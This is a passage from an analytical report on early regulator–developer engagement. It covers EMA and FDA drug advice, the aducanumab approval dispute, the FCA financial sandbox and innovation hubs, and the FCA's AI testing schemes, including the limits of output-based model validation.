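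The other reason is statistical. The developer has to choose the trial's main outcome (the primary endpoint) and the method of analysis before anyone sees the results. A test at the usual 5 percent threshold has a one in 20 chance of showing an effect when the drug does nothing. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks positive rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and analysts who choose the outcome after seeing the data can pick that one. A trial that measured the wrong thing or gave the wrong dose therefore usually needs a second trial to correct the mistake.

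A drug's developer chooses the molecule before phase 1. By the end of phase 2, the plan for the decisive trial is the main thing a regulator can still easily improve.

### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, offers a similar service called scientific advice at any stage of development, and charges for it. According to EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, the developer submits questions and its own proposed answers, and two members of a working party each assemble a team to assess them. The working party may then meet the developer, particularly when it disagrees with the plan, and it often consults patients. The EMA's main committee on human medicines adopts the final advice, which binds neither side.

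The EMA gives advice only on future work. It will discuss whether a planned trial would last long enough or include the right patients, but it won't say whether existing phase 3 results are adequate for approval until it reviews the application. This rule keeps officials from committing to a judgment of a drug's results before they have seen the whole case.

The main complaint about this system is its secrecy. The French drug bulletin Prescrire argued in *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) that a public agency should set trial standards through detailed public guidelines, not confidential advice tailored to individual companies. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the EMA, responding to such criticism, conceded that following its advice makes approval more likely, but stressed that the advice concerns strategy and does not evaluate data in advance.

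The EMA still keeps advice confidential during development, arguing that disclosure might discourage research. But for medicines whose assessment it finished after 1 January 2019, its public report summarises the developer's questions, the main advice and whether the developer followed it. Outsiders can therefore check the advice on a drug, but only after the drug is approved.

### Does following advice lead to approval?

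European regulators decided 188 applications between 2004 and 2007. In 59 of these, the developer had taken advice on at least one of three features of its main trials: the primary endpoint, the comparison treatment and the statistical method. The published odds ratios correspond to these approval counts:

| Developer | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Took advice and followed it | 39 | 38 (97%) |
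| Took advice and did not follow it | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Took no advice on these features | 129 | 93 (72%) |

Developers who took advice won approval about as often as those who didn't (44 of 59, or 75 percent, compared with 72 percent). Those who followed the advice did much better. Their estimated odds of approval were about 15 times those of developers without advice, but the plausible range runs from 2 to 111 times because only one of them failed.

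In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, Hofer, Jakobsson and colleagues (2015) examined the plan each developer first submitted and the trial it eventually ran, for applications from 2008 to 2012. They could judge both in 118 cases. European assessors had found 79 of the original plans, or two thirds, unacceptable as a basis for approval. Of the 50 developers who then changed their trials to follow the advice, 43 (86 percent) succeeded, compared with 12 (41 percent) of the 29 who did not. Developers whose plans were acceptable from the start and who kept to them succeeded 84 percent of the time.

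These figures show that early engagement changed many designs. They also suggest that it works better before the decisive trials than during them. Of 90 developers who sought advice beforehand, 20 did not comply with it. Of 28 who sought it while the trials were under way, ten did not comply, and only two of those ten won approval. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with trials being hard to change once they have started. Even so, developers often seek advice late. *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnstrom, 2017) reports that 56 percent of requests in 2016 concerned medicines in phase III and 27 percent concerned medicines in phase II.

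It is less clear whether the advice caused the approvals, because well-run firms may be more likely both to follow advice and to succeed without it. In the 2004–2007 applications, large companies complied with advice 84 percent of the time, medium-sized ones 60 percent and small ones 25 percent, and larger companies also won approval more often. Compliance still predicted success after adjusting for company size, but the adjustment could not account for unmeasured factors, such as the skill of the trial team or how promising the drug had looked in phase 2.

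Hofer and colleagues found that applications that followed the advice drew an average of 2.7 major objections about clinical effectiveness, against 3.9 for those that did not. The gap was wider for manufacturing quality and pre-clinical work, at 1.6 objections against 4.3. But the researchers judged compliance only on the endpoint, comparison treatment and statistics of the clinical trials, and following that advice should have little effect on manufacturing or animal studies. Part of the difference is therefore probably because better-organised firms were more likely to follow the advice.

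Developers who skip advice are also unrepresentative. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* reports that 18 applicants had taken no advice and 78 had taken some. Most of the drugs without advice belonged to an established class, so their developers may have already known what regulators wanted.

The agency that gives the advice also assesses the application. A developer who follows the advice may win approval because its trial is better, or because assessors are reluctant to reject a design their colleagues recommended. The European figures cannot show which explanation is right. EMA staff also wrote the study of 2008–2012 that produced those figures, as Mezher (2015) noted in *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval*.

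### Breakthrough therapy: more advice, faster development

The American breakthrough therapy designation is a better test of whether advice itself has an effect, because it began on a known date. Congress created it in 2012 for drugs that treat serious conditions and whose early trials suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Senior FDA staff advise the developer intensively on matters such as the choice of patients, endpoint and control group. The developer may also submit parts of its application for review before the rest is ready. The legal standard for approval stays the same, and Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the scheme.

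Chandra, Kao and colleagues, one of whom works at the FDA, studied 396 new drugs that the agency approved between 2006 and 2018, 60 of which had breakthrough status. Comparing these 60 directly with the others would be misleading, because breakthrough drugs are more often cancer treatments and more often benefit from other expedited schemes.

The researchers therefore looked for drugs from before the scheme that would probably have qualified for it. They matched on molecule type, disease area, other expedited status, known safety warnings and whether the company was publicly listed. This gave 23 counterparts for the 60 breakthrough drugs. They matched 167 recent drugs without the designation to 109 older ones in the same way. They compared the change in development times for breakthrough drugs with the change for the other drugs, a method called difference-in-differences.

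Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary drugs took 5 percent longer to develop after 2012 than before, and breakthrough drugs took 19 percent less time than their older counterparts. If breakthrough drugs would otherwise have slowed down like the rest, the scheme cut their development time by 23 percent (1 − 0.81/1.05).

The researchers found the same figure. Time to the application fell by 23 percent, whether measured from the start of phase 3 or phase 2. Chandra and colleagues reported the same result in the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in February 2026. Using a different method, Stern (2024), a co-author of that study, estimated that the time from the end-of-phase-2 meeting to approval fell by 30 percent. In Stern's study, FDA experts chose the comparison drugs.

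Three findings support the idea that guidance shortened development time. The breakthrough scheme did not shorten the FDA's own review of applications, which it was not designed to do. Drugs on the FDA's Fast Track, an older scheme with most of the same benefits but without the intensive guidance from senior staff, showed no reduction in development time. In the last phase of trials, the breakthrough scheme helped less experienced firms most, as one would expect if it supplied knowledge that large firms already had.

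The team measured safety by dividing the number of adverse events reported to the FDA by the number of prescriptions, over periods of two to six months after approval. Breakthrough drugs drew more reports in total, but no more per patient. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 20 percent, but they provide little evidence about harms that are rare or take years to appear.

Breakthrough status also made phase 3 trials 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients randomly and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who gets the drug. The researchers point out that such trials can be appropriate when a disease has a well-known course or when denying patients the drug would be unethical. They may also recruit patients more easily. But random assignment and blinding help establish whether a drug works, which adverse event reports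 cannot show. Some of the 23 percent may therefore come from accepting weaker evidence of benefit.

This study handles selection bias better than the others described here because it compares similar drugs before and after a rule change, instead of comparing firms that followed advice with firms that did not. However, the researchers could match drugs by type but not by phase 2 results, and a drug with a very large effect needs a shorter trial with or without guidance. The sample also contains only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether close contact with the FDA helped weak drugs win approval.

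### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

The best-known dispute over close contact between regulators and drug companies concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It is an antibody that removes clumps of a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain. When Biogen began two phase 3 trials of identical design in 2015, nobody knew whether removing these clumps slows the disease. Patients with early Alzheimer's received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The primary endpoint was the change in their scores on an 18-point scale of how well they could think and manage daily life.

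On 21 March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials. An independent committee had looked at data from about half of the patients and concluded that neither trial was likely to succeed. Data had continued to arrive while the committee worked, and the fuller set looked different. Compared with patients on placebo, those on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less in Study 302 but did slightly worse in Study 301.

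Biogen and the FDA's neurology reviewers thought a change of dose might explain the conflict. People with a gene variant called APOE ε4 are more prone to the drug's main side effect, brain abnormalities visible on scans, so trial patients with the variant started on a lower maximum dose, which Biogen raised partway through. Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its patients with the variant received a full course at the higher dose.

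FDA statisticians found evidence against this explanation. Among patients covered by the new rule, the low dose did better than the high dose in Study 302, and the two doses did about equally well in Study 301. People without the gene variant had taken the high dose throughout, yet generally benefited less than those with it. Only another trial, with the right dose from the start, could settle the question.

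### The FDA and Biogen work together

At a conference in Philadelphia in May 2019, Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, discussed the stopped trials with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers. Dunn suggested a formal Type C meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the two sides agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the staffs of two House committees, describes what followed.

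The joint group first met on 2 July. According to the minutes, which the committees released in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), its first task was the "virtual completion" of the two trials, which meant using simulation to estimate what the missing data would have shown. A small team from both sides planned to talk twice a week and to call Dunn and Biogen's head of clinical development once a week. The minutes include a reminder to maintain scientific rigour and a commitment to move as fast as possible.

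Over the next year FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The FDA could not give an exact number because it had kept no complete record. Biogen wrote up the working group's meetings and emailed its notes to the agency. At least 66 of the calls and email exchanges had no official record beyond the messages that scheduled them.

The FDA committed to this joint work before it knew what the data showed. Its officials said in June 2019 that they needed more analysis to judge whether the results could support approval, and they did not have most of the answers until the end of September. By then an FDA statistician had concluded that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. Statisticians attended the first meetings, but after they raised concerns, in about October, the group stopped inviting them.

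The EMA's rule against judging existing results in advice meetings is meant to prevent this kind of entanglement. The FDA has no such rule for its Type C meetings.

### The joint briefing document and the vote

Biogen completed its application for aducanumab in July 2020. That November the FDA asked a committee of outside experts to advise on it. For such meetings the FDA and the company normally write separate briefing papers, so that advisers can compare the two views. This time they wrote a single document together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and only when its own reviewers agreed.

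The FDA's neurology reviewers and statisticians disagreed about aducanumab. The neurology reviewers worked with Biogen on a joint document for at least a month before the statisticians learned of it, leaving the statisticians two or three days to comment. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its own arguments. In October an FDA official asked the company to move a paragraph from the FDA's section into Biogen's, and the final version included the change. Pharma Manufacturing (2020) reported that the document described the evidence from Study 302 as "exceptionally persuasive".

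The eleven advisers met on 6 November. Ten voted that Study 302 could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of the other results, and one was uncertain. On whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, five voted yes and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. Some members complained that they could not easily tell the FDA's view from Biogen's, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

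### Approval by another route

The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior officials responded unfavourably after hearing the neurologists and statisticians argue their cases. Within three weeks the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval instead. This route is for serious diseases that lack good treatments, and approval can be based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab the surrogate was the removal of amyloid.

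According to the council's minutes, the statisticians found little or no link between how much amyloid individual patients lost in Study 302 and how they fared. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists answered that patient-level data can hide a real relationship, and that groups that lost more amyloid did better on average, both in aducanumab trials and in trials of similar drugs. The statisticians replied that the group-level pattern depended heavily on an earlier, smaller trial.

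The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 without asking its outside advisers about the surrogate endpoint, and three of them resigned in protest. The approved label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people with early disease. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

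Others then limited the drug's use. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals declined to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Aduhelm had earned $3 million in 2021, although Biogen had hoped for peak sales of $18 billion a year. The EMA's medicines committee had recommended refusing the drug in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. On 31 January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's drugs and that safety or efficacy concerns had not prompted the decision.

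As a result, nobody will learn from that trial whether aducanumab helps patients.

### Did Biogen capture the FDA?

A month after the advisers' vote, the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained to the FDA that the collaboration had compromised the independence of the agency's neuroscience staff, which led the agency to review its own conduct. The review was finished a week before the approval. It found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint briefing document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so strongly. But it found the earlier contacts appropriate, given how few treatments Alzheimer's patients had.

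The House committees' staffs were harsher, finding that the review had departed from the FDA's own guidance and procedures, that the agency kept poor records, and that the joint document failed to represent the statisticians' views. They also criticized the sudden change of approval pathway and the broad label, which Biogen accepted despite internal doubts about the evidence for patients outside the trials.

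The FDA has a reasonable defence. It told reporters that "it is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" because it needs adequate information to make decisions (Fortune, 2022). It also said that it based its approval on its scientific evaluation of the data, ABC News reported. Later research partly supported its choice of surrogate. Lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, slowed decline modestly in a trial of 1,795 people, and the FDA granted it full approval in July 2023. But a similar drug from Roche, gantenerumab, failed in two trials in 2022.

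Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with what the public interest required. A workable answer is that the FDA should approve a drug only if reviewers free of the company's influence would judge that the evidence meets the legal standard. Ordinary approval would probably have failed this test, since the statisticians, the outside advisers and the senior council all doubted the case for it. Accelerated approval is a closer call, because qualified reviewers inside the agency disagreed in good faith about amyloid.

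Policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted. Biogen won approval for its drug based on trials it had abandoned, with a label wider than those trials supported.

It is less clear that Biogen's efforts caused the shift. The company sought close contact with the FDA, and one of its documents describes a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". But Dunn suggested the first formal meeting, and the FDA's minutes recorded the view that joint analysis would work best. The change to accelerated approval followed a setback inside the FDA, and none of the committees' main findings attributes it to pressure from Biogen. Sympathy for patients with no good treatment could explain much of what the officials did, as could their year of work on the drug.

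The record shows officials losing their distance from a product they were supposed to judge, but it does not prove capture. Genus and Stirling's example of lead research illustrates the same risk. The FDA's internal checks partly worked, since its statisticians kept objecting and the council listened to them. But the neurology office controlled who joined the working group and what the advisers read, so the strongest objections reached outsiders late and weakened.

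### What changed afterwards

The FDA's internal review recommended that the agency use joint briefing documents only when it has a single view of the data, and that it keep better records of contacts between formal meetings. In July 2021 the head of its new drugs office proposed written good practices for advisory committees, regular training on record-keeping and a workshop on handling scientific disagreement. The agency told the House committees in August 2022 that it was still carrying out the recommendations.

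Congress changed accelerated approval in a law that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022, the day the House report came out. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can use a quicker procedure to withdraw drugs whose trials fail or never finish. Under the old rules, Biogen could have sold Aduhelm for eight years before completing its trial. The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval and, in January 2025, raised concerns about how the FDA had handled three of them, including Aduhelm.

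The FDA also has new guidance on formal meetings, dated August 2026, but it does little about the problem that aducanumab exposed. It finalises a September 2023 draft and replaces a 2017 version, according to the FDA's notice of publication. It adds the newer meeting types and lets developers send written questions to clarify the FDA's answers. The 2017 version already required the FDA to issue minutes within 30 days. The new guidance has no rule on joint briefing documents, and it covers only meetings that a developer requests through the formal process. The aducanumab working group did most of its business in calls and emails outside that process. For those, FDA reviewers relied on an internal manual that told project managers to archive "substantive" calls but did not define the word.

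## The UK financial sandbox and innovation hubs

Most financial products reach the public without the kind of human trials that drugs must go through before they are sold. A British firm that wants to offer payments, investment advice or consumer credit does need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. This can leave a start-up with an unusual product stuck, because it is not allowed to test the product on customers without authorisation but has little evidence to support its application until it does.

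In November 2015 the FCA proposed a regulatory sandbox in which firms could test products on a limited number of real customers under supervision. It opened to applications in June 2016 as the first scheme of its kind, and the FCA says more than 95 other regulators have copied it. The founding report, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), listed four expected benefits. Ideas would reach the market faster and perhaps more cheaply, innovators would find it easier to raise money, and firms would test more products. The fourth benefit, and the only one about changing a product's design, was that the FCA could make sure new products had consumer safeguards built in.

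### How a firm goes through the sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and serve the British market, be genuinely new, and benefit consumers. The firm must be ready to test, with a plan, enough money and staff, and a way to compensate customers for harm. It must also need the sandbox. A firm is less likely to qualify if it has its own FCA supervisor or a large compliance department, or if its product easily fits the existing rules. The scheme is therefore aimed at products that fit the rules badly, from which the FCA has the most to learn.

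According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, officials take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment. If it does, a panel of senior staff assesses it over eight to twelve weeks. Firms cannot appeal, and those that fail the first stage get no detailed feedback. An accepted firm works with a case officer for about four weeks to prepare the test. If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm also applies to the FCA's authorisations department for restricted authorisation, which permits only what the test plan covers. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm must report its results within three months of finishing, and it can then apply to have the restrictions lifted.

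The sandbox gives firms only limited relief from the rules. The FCA can give a firm informal or individual guidance, waive particular rules, or issue a "no enforcement action letter". But according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, a firm carrying out a regulated activity still needs authorisation or registration. The FCA does not insure customers against losses, so their protection depends on the safeguards in the test plan. In the sandbox's first year, every firm had to prepare an exit plan for closing its test without harming customers.

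Firms cannot use the sandbox to test taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running a trading venue, and these exclusions cover some of the products whose failure would harm customers most. In the sandbox's first year, small start-ups struggled to win even restricted authorisation as insurers or trading venues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its Regulatory Sandbox* (2017).

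The sandbox has also become harder to enter. The table uses figures from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). It leaves out the first three months of 2024, for which the FCA gives no separate count.

| Period | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five cohorts, 2016–2019 | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts, 2020–2021 | 126 | 35 | 28% |
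| After the seventh cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The number of sandbox places has stayed roughly level since 2024, while applications have nearly tripled. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the two most common reasons for refusal in the latest year were that the firm did not need the sandbox (59 percent of refusals) and that the product was not new enough (58 percent). An application can be refused for both reasons.

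### Advice without a test

Most regulators that want early contact with financial start-ups begin with an innovation hub, which gives only non-binding advice. *FinTech: Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation Hubs* (2019), a report by the European Union's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, found hubs in 21 member states and sandboxes in only five. The authorities also stressed that a sandbox could not waive requirements of EU law, so in both schemes officials work with the discretion they already have.

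Ross Buckley, Douglas Arner and colleagues argued in *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020) that innovation hubs provide the benefits usually credited to sandboxes, with fewer drawbacks. In their view, sandboxes get credit for advice that comes from the hubs operating alongside them. A sandbox also requires money, skilled staff and sometimes new legislation, and can admit only a few firms. They recommended that regulators build a good hub first and add a sandbox only where appropriate.

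The FCA's experience gives this argument some support. The FCA calls all its services together the Innovation Hub, but only Innovation Pathways, which answers firms' questions about the rules, works as a hub. By the end of 2023, Innovation Pathways had accepted 735 of 2,000 applicants and the sandbox had accepted 172 of 629, so the hub had helped more than four times as many firms. Many firms accepted into the sandbox never tested their product. The share that did was 44 percent among wholesale firms, which serve other businesses, and 25 percent among firms that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens. Any benefit to the rest must have come from advice or from being accepted.

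The argument for hubs is weaker when the aim is to find flaws. Buckley and colleagues were asking how a country can build up a financial technology industry, and for that purpose a quick answer about licences may help most firms more than a supervised test. But through a hub, a regulator learns only what the firm already knows and chooses to describe. If customers misread an app's warnings, or an algorithm recommends risky funds to people close to retirement, someone has to watch the product in use to find out.

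### Does entry help firms raise money?

The fullest study of the sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), looks at investment in the firms that entered. The first five cohorts joined at different dates between November 2016 and April 2019, so the paper uses difference-in-differences, as the study of breakthrough drugs did, with firms that had not yet entered as the comparison group. Age, location and revenue status mostly did not predict which cohort a firm joined, which supports the comparison.

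The main sample contained 56 young firms, tracked quarterly from 2014 to mid-2019. In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1 percent chance of raising any capital. Entering the sandbox increased this by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. It also increased the amount raised by about 15 percent, an estimated $700,000 for a deal of average size.

They then repeated the analysis, matching 54 sandbox firms to 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox. The estimates hardly changed. Sandbox firms raised 15.1 percent more capital and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to raise any. The gain was largest in the first year and faded after about two years.

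The 15 percent figure is less certain than the increase in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs. This is a common method, but its result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a firm's chance of closing a $4.7 million deal, the average size, rises by 3.1 percentage points and nothing else changes. The average logarithm then rises by about 0.05 if amounts are in millions of dollars and by about 0.48 if they are in dollars, which would be read as gains of 5 and 48 percent. The researchers also found a clear positive effect with methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

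The sandbox helped firms most when investors knew little about them. Young firms gained more than older ones, and new and foreign investors increased their stakes more than existing and British ones. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as the others, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the case officer's guidance, which a hub could also provide.

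Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They compared sandbox firms' performance with that of similar outsiders and with the firms' own performance before entry. Participants did better than outsiders, but no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms and did little to strengthen them. However, the fundraising comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched outsiders, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

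Selection may also explain why sandbox firms survive more often. Cornelli and colleagues found that about 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 percent of matched firms. But the FCA chooses firms that have a tested plan and enough resources, and such firms would be more likely to survive even without the sandbox.

Neither team could measure whether customers gained. Cornelli and colleagues had no systematic data on revenue or customer numbers, and judged it too early to assess the effect on consumers or competition. The money a firm raises is a poor measure of customer benefit, because investors will also back a product that profits from customers' mistakes. A direct study would compare complaints, losses and prices at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. Neither study addresses whether the tests changed the products.

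### Did products or rules change?

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 went on to test. The best figure on design comes from the FCA's own review of that year. Around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort used what they learned to change their business model significantly before a wider launch, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in that cohort were continuing towards a wider launch.

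These changes are hard to interpret because firms used the tests to learn about demand and pricing as well as risk. If a firm finds nobody will pay for its app and starts selling to banks instead, it has changed its business model without making anything safer. Unlike the European study of drug advice, the sandbox figures do not show which changes addressed the regulator's objections.

The FCA's influence on products is clearer in other cases. *FCA Sandbox* (Hartley, 2017) reports that the FCA insisted that a human adviser check the algorithm's recommendations in every automated investment advice service tested in the first year. This protected customers during the test, but it meant the FCA did not observe the fully automated product that firms hoped to sell. More recently, Count Finance tested an app that gives fully automated advice. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the test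 covered the algorithm's performance and the firm's internal controls, and the firm refined its approach while serving live customers.

The hub's advice can also change a product's design. The Australian firm moneyGPS asked Innovation Pathways whether its financial guidance tool would need British authorisation. The FCA's informal answer led the firm to narrow its British product and enter the market through a partner. The FCA chose these examples to illustrate its work, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

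The FCA also uses tests to inform its own rules, and has recently started doing so deliberately. A group of firms in the sandbox has been trying out proposed requirements for stablecoins, which are digital tokens that issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one unit of a currency. The FCA (2026) says the group will provide evidence for policy. If a proposed rule proves unworkable, the FCA can still rewrite it easily, as Collingridge would have wished, because few firms have built systems around it. The stablecoin tests show that the FCA is gathering evidence before it settles a rule, but they don't yet provide an example of a test changing one.

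### Favoured firms, official approval and growth

Critics of sandboxes object first to how firms are selected. In *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell warned that a sandbox can give the firms it accepts an advantage over their competitors. If entry increases a firm's chance of raising money by half, rejected firms miss a large benefit. The FCA accepted one applicant in ten in the latest year. It publishes the names of the firms it accepts but not of those it rejects, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose fairly.

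The FCA can reply that its criteria are public and that firms outside the sandbox faced no stricter rules after it opened. A better defence comes from Hellmann and colleagues, who found that in industries where a firm entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared and other start-ups raised more money. This may be because rivals can copy what the first firm agrees with the regulator. For instance, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. The evidence is not conclusive, because a booming industry would attract both sandbox firms and other start-ups.

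The second complaint is that investors and customers mistake entry for approval. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska called this "riskwashing" in a 2022 article, arguing that the regulator's involvement makes new products look safer than they are. Deloitte (2018) interviewed sandbox firms and found that market credibility was among their main reasons for applying. Cornelli and colleagues found that fundraising was already higher in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished. At least at first, then, investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, not to test results.

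The FCA tells applicants that it cannot endorse their business and advises them not to apply if they want an endorsement. Its publicity weakens these warnings. In its review of ten years of innovation services, the FCA advertised that sandbox firms are 50 percent more likely to raise funding than their peers, but it did not mention another study that found no funding gain after firms entered the sandbox.

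The FCA checks mainly that a product is new and the test is safe, and a bad product can meet both conditions. Passing these checks is therefore an unreliable signal of quality, though a firm that passes may still be a better risk. An accurate signal would do little harm and could help small firms with good products, which struggle to prove their quality.

The third complaint concerns the regulator's motives. The FCA has a duty to promote competition in consumers' interests, and since 2023 it has also had a secondary legal objective of supporting the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy. *Innovation Insights* promises to work more closely with government on competitiveness. An official whose employer wants the sandbox to produce successful companies may find it harder to tell a participating company that its product is flawed.

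The FCA's defenders can point out that the law ranks consumer protection above the growth objective, that the FCA turns away most sandbox applicants, and that the authorisations department handles the licence, not the case officer who helped the firm. That separation matters because the FDA ran into trouble when the officials who worked with Biogen also controlled what the agency's outside advisers read. Critics have identified a motive for capture, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that policy moved towards the industry, and research on the sandbox has measured fundraising instead.

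### The FCA's AI schemes

AI is now the most common technology among applicants to the FCA's sandbox and Innovation Pathways. In the first ten years of the FCA's innovation services, up to the end of 2023, 370 of 2,629 applications (about 14 percent) involved AI. The share was 31 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in the figures the FCA published in November 2026. Around 70 percent of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old.

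The FCA has added two schemes specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, which began in September 2025, helps firms that are still experimenting. It gives them specialist advice and a secure cloud workspace with powerful chips, AI software and artificial datasets that imitate financial records. The firms work on ideas such as detecting fraud or helping vulnerable customers, and present their results at the end. Because the programme relies on artificial and curated data, it is more like a shared laboratory than like the original sandbox. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page states that taking part is not approval or endorsement.

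The first group had 22 firms, chosen from 132 applicants. The second has 21 organisations, chosen from 199 applicants, and runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026. It includes the insurer and pension company Scottish Widows, the charity Money Advice Trust and several start-ups. The chipmaker Nvidia and the platform company NayaOne already supported the scheme, and Anthropic is supplying the second group with its Claude models, the programming assistant Claude Code, and Claude Cowork. In its announcement, the FCA described the scheme as central to its commitment to economic growth and said it intends to avoid new regulations for AI and rely on its existing rules.

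The other scheme, AI Live Testing, is for firms that are ready to use AI with customers or in their operations. Seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined the first group in late 2025. Eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, provides technical help. The firms' uses include investment guidance, credit score insights, money-laundering checks, and AI agents that make payments. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

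AI Live Testing admits large banks, whose own supervisors and compliance departments count against them under the original sandbox's "need for support" test. This lets the FCA see AI in firms that already have millions of customers, where a flaw would do the most damage.

### What the FCA can see of a model

A financial AI product usually has two layers. The firm designs the outer layer, deciding which information the system receives, which tools it can use, when a person checks its work and how it is monitored. The inner layer is a general model, often from another company, whose developer chose its internal structure and training data. Both layers are part of the system's architecture, but the FCA learns much more about the outer one through its schemes.

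On the first layer, the firm can answer questions, and the FCA can ask for changes. The FCA has learned, for example, that applicants to AI Live Testing use agents, small language models and "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. These differences affect supervision because an agent that can move money needs a spending limit, while a system with explicit rules may let an inspector check some decisions line by line. If a bank has built its own model, the FCA can also question the people who designed it.

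Models from outside suppliers are harder to examine. The FCA's consultation on AI Live Testing drew 67 responses, most from organisations it does not regulate. Some respondents complained that suppliers could not or would not describe their algorithms, known biases in the training data or margins of error. Others said that suppliers continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) also records that some firms were relying only on models they had built themselves because they could not examine anyone else's. The summary reports respondents' views, not FCA policy.

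The July 2026 group has the same limitation. In its announcement, the FCA promised participants access to Claude and its tools but did not mention any disclosure of how Anthropic built the models. Participants can change the instructions, data and safeguards around Claude, but Anthropic controls the models' layers and training and decides when a new version replaces the old one. If Anthropic changed how its models compute an answer, the FCA might notice a difference in their output but would have to ask Anthropic for the reason.

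The FCA's answer so far is to judge systems by their results. It plans to explore what its *FS25/5* (2025) calls "output-driven validation". Some respondents argued that reliably good outcomes might provide enough assurance when nobody can explain a model's inner workings step by step. This is sensible for many purposes. For example, a lender can check whether an assistant explains interest rates correctly without knowing how many layers the model has.

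However, output tests can miss rare errors. If an assistant answers 3,000 test questions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Over a million conversations a month, that would mean up to 1,000 serious errors. The estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that the supplier does not change the model afterwards. Respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in use than it did in testing.

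Several firms in the July 2026 group are using Claude for different financial tasks, so a weakness in the model could appear in several projects at once. A single firm would see only its own case and might blame its own software, but the FCA can compare cases, provided that firms report failures as readily as successes. A public showcase gives them little reason to do so. Respondents to the consultation asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision. This would encourage firms to be candid, but it might also leave supervisors unaware of problems the testing team had found.

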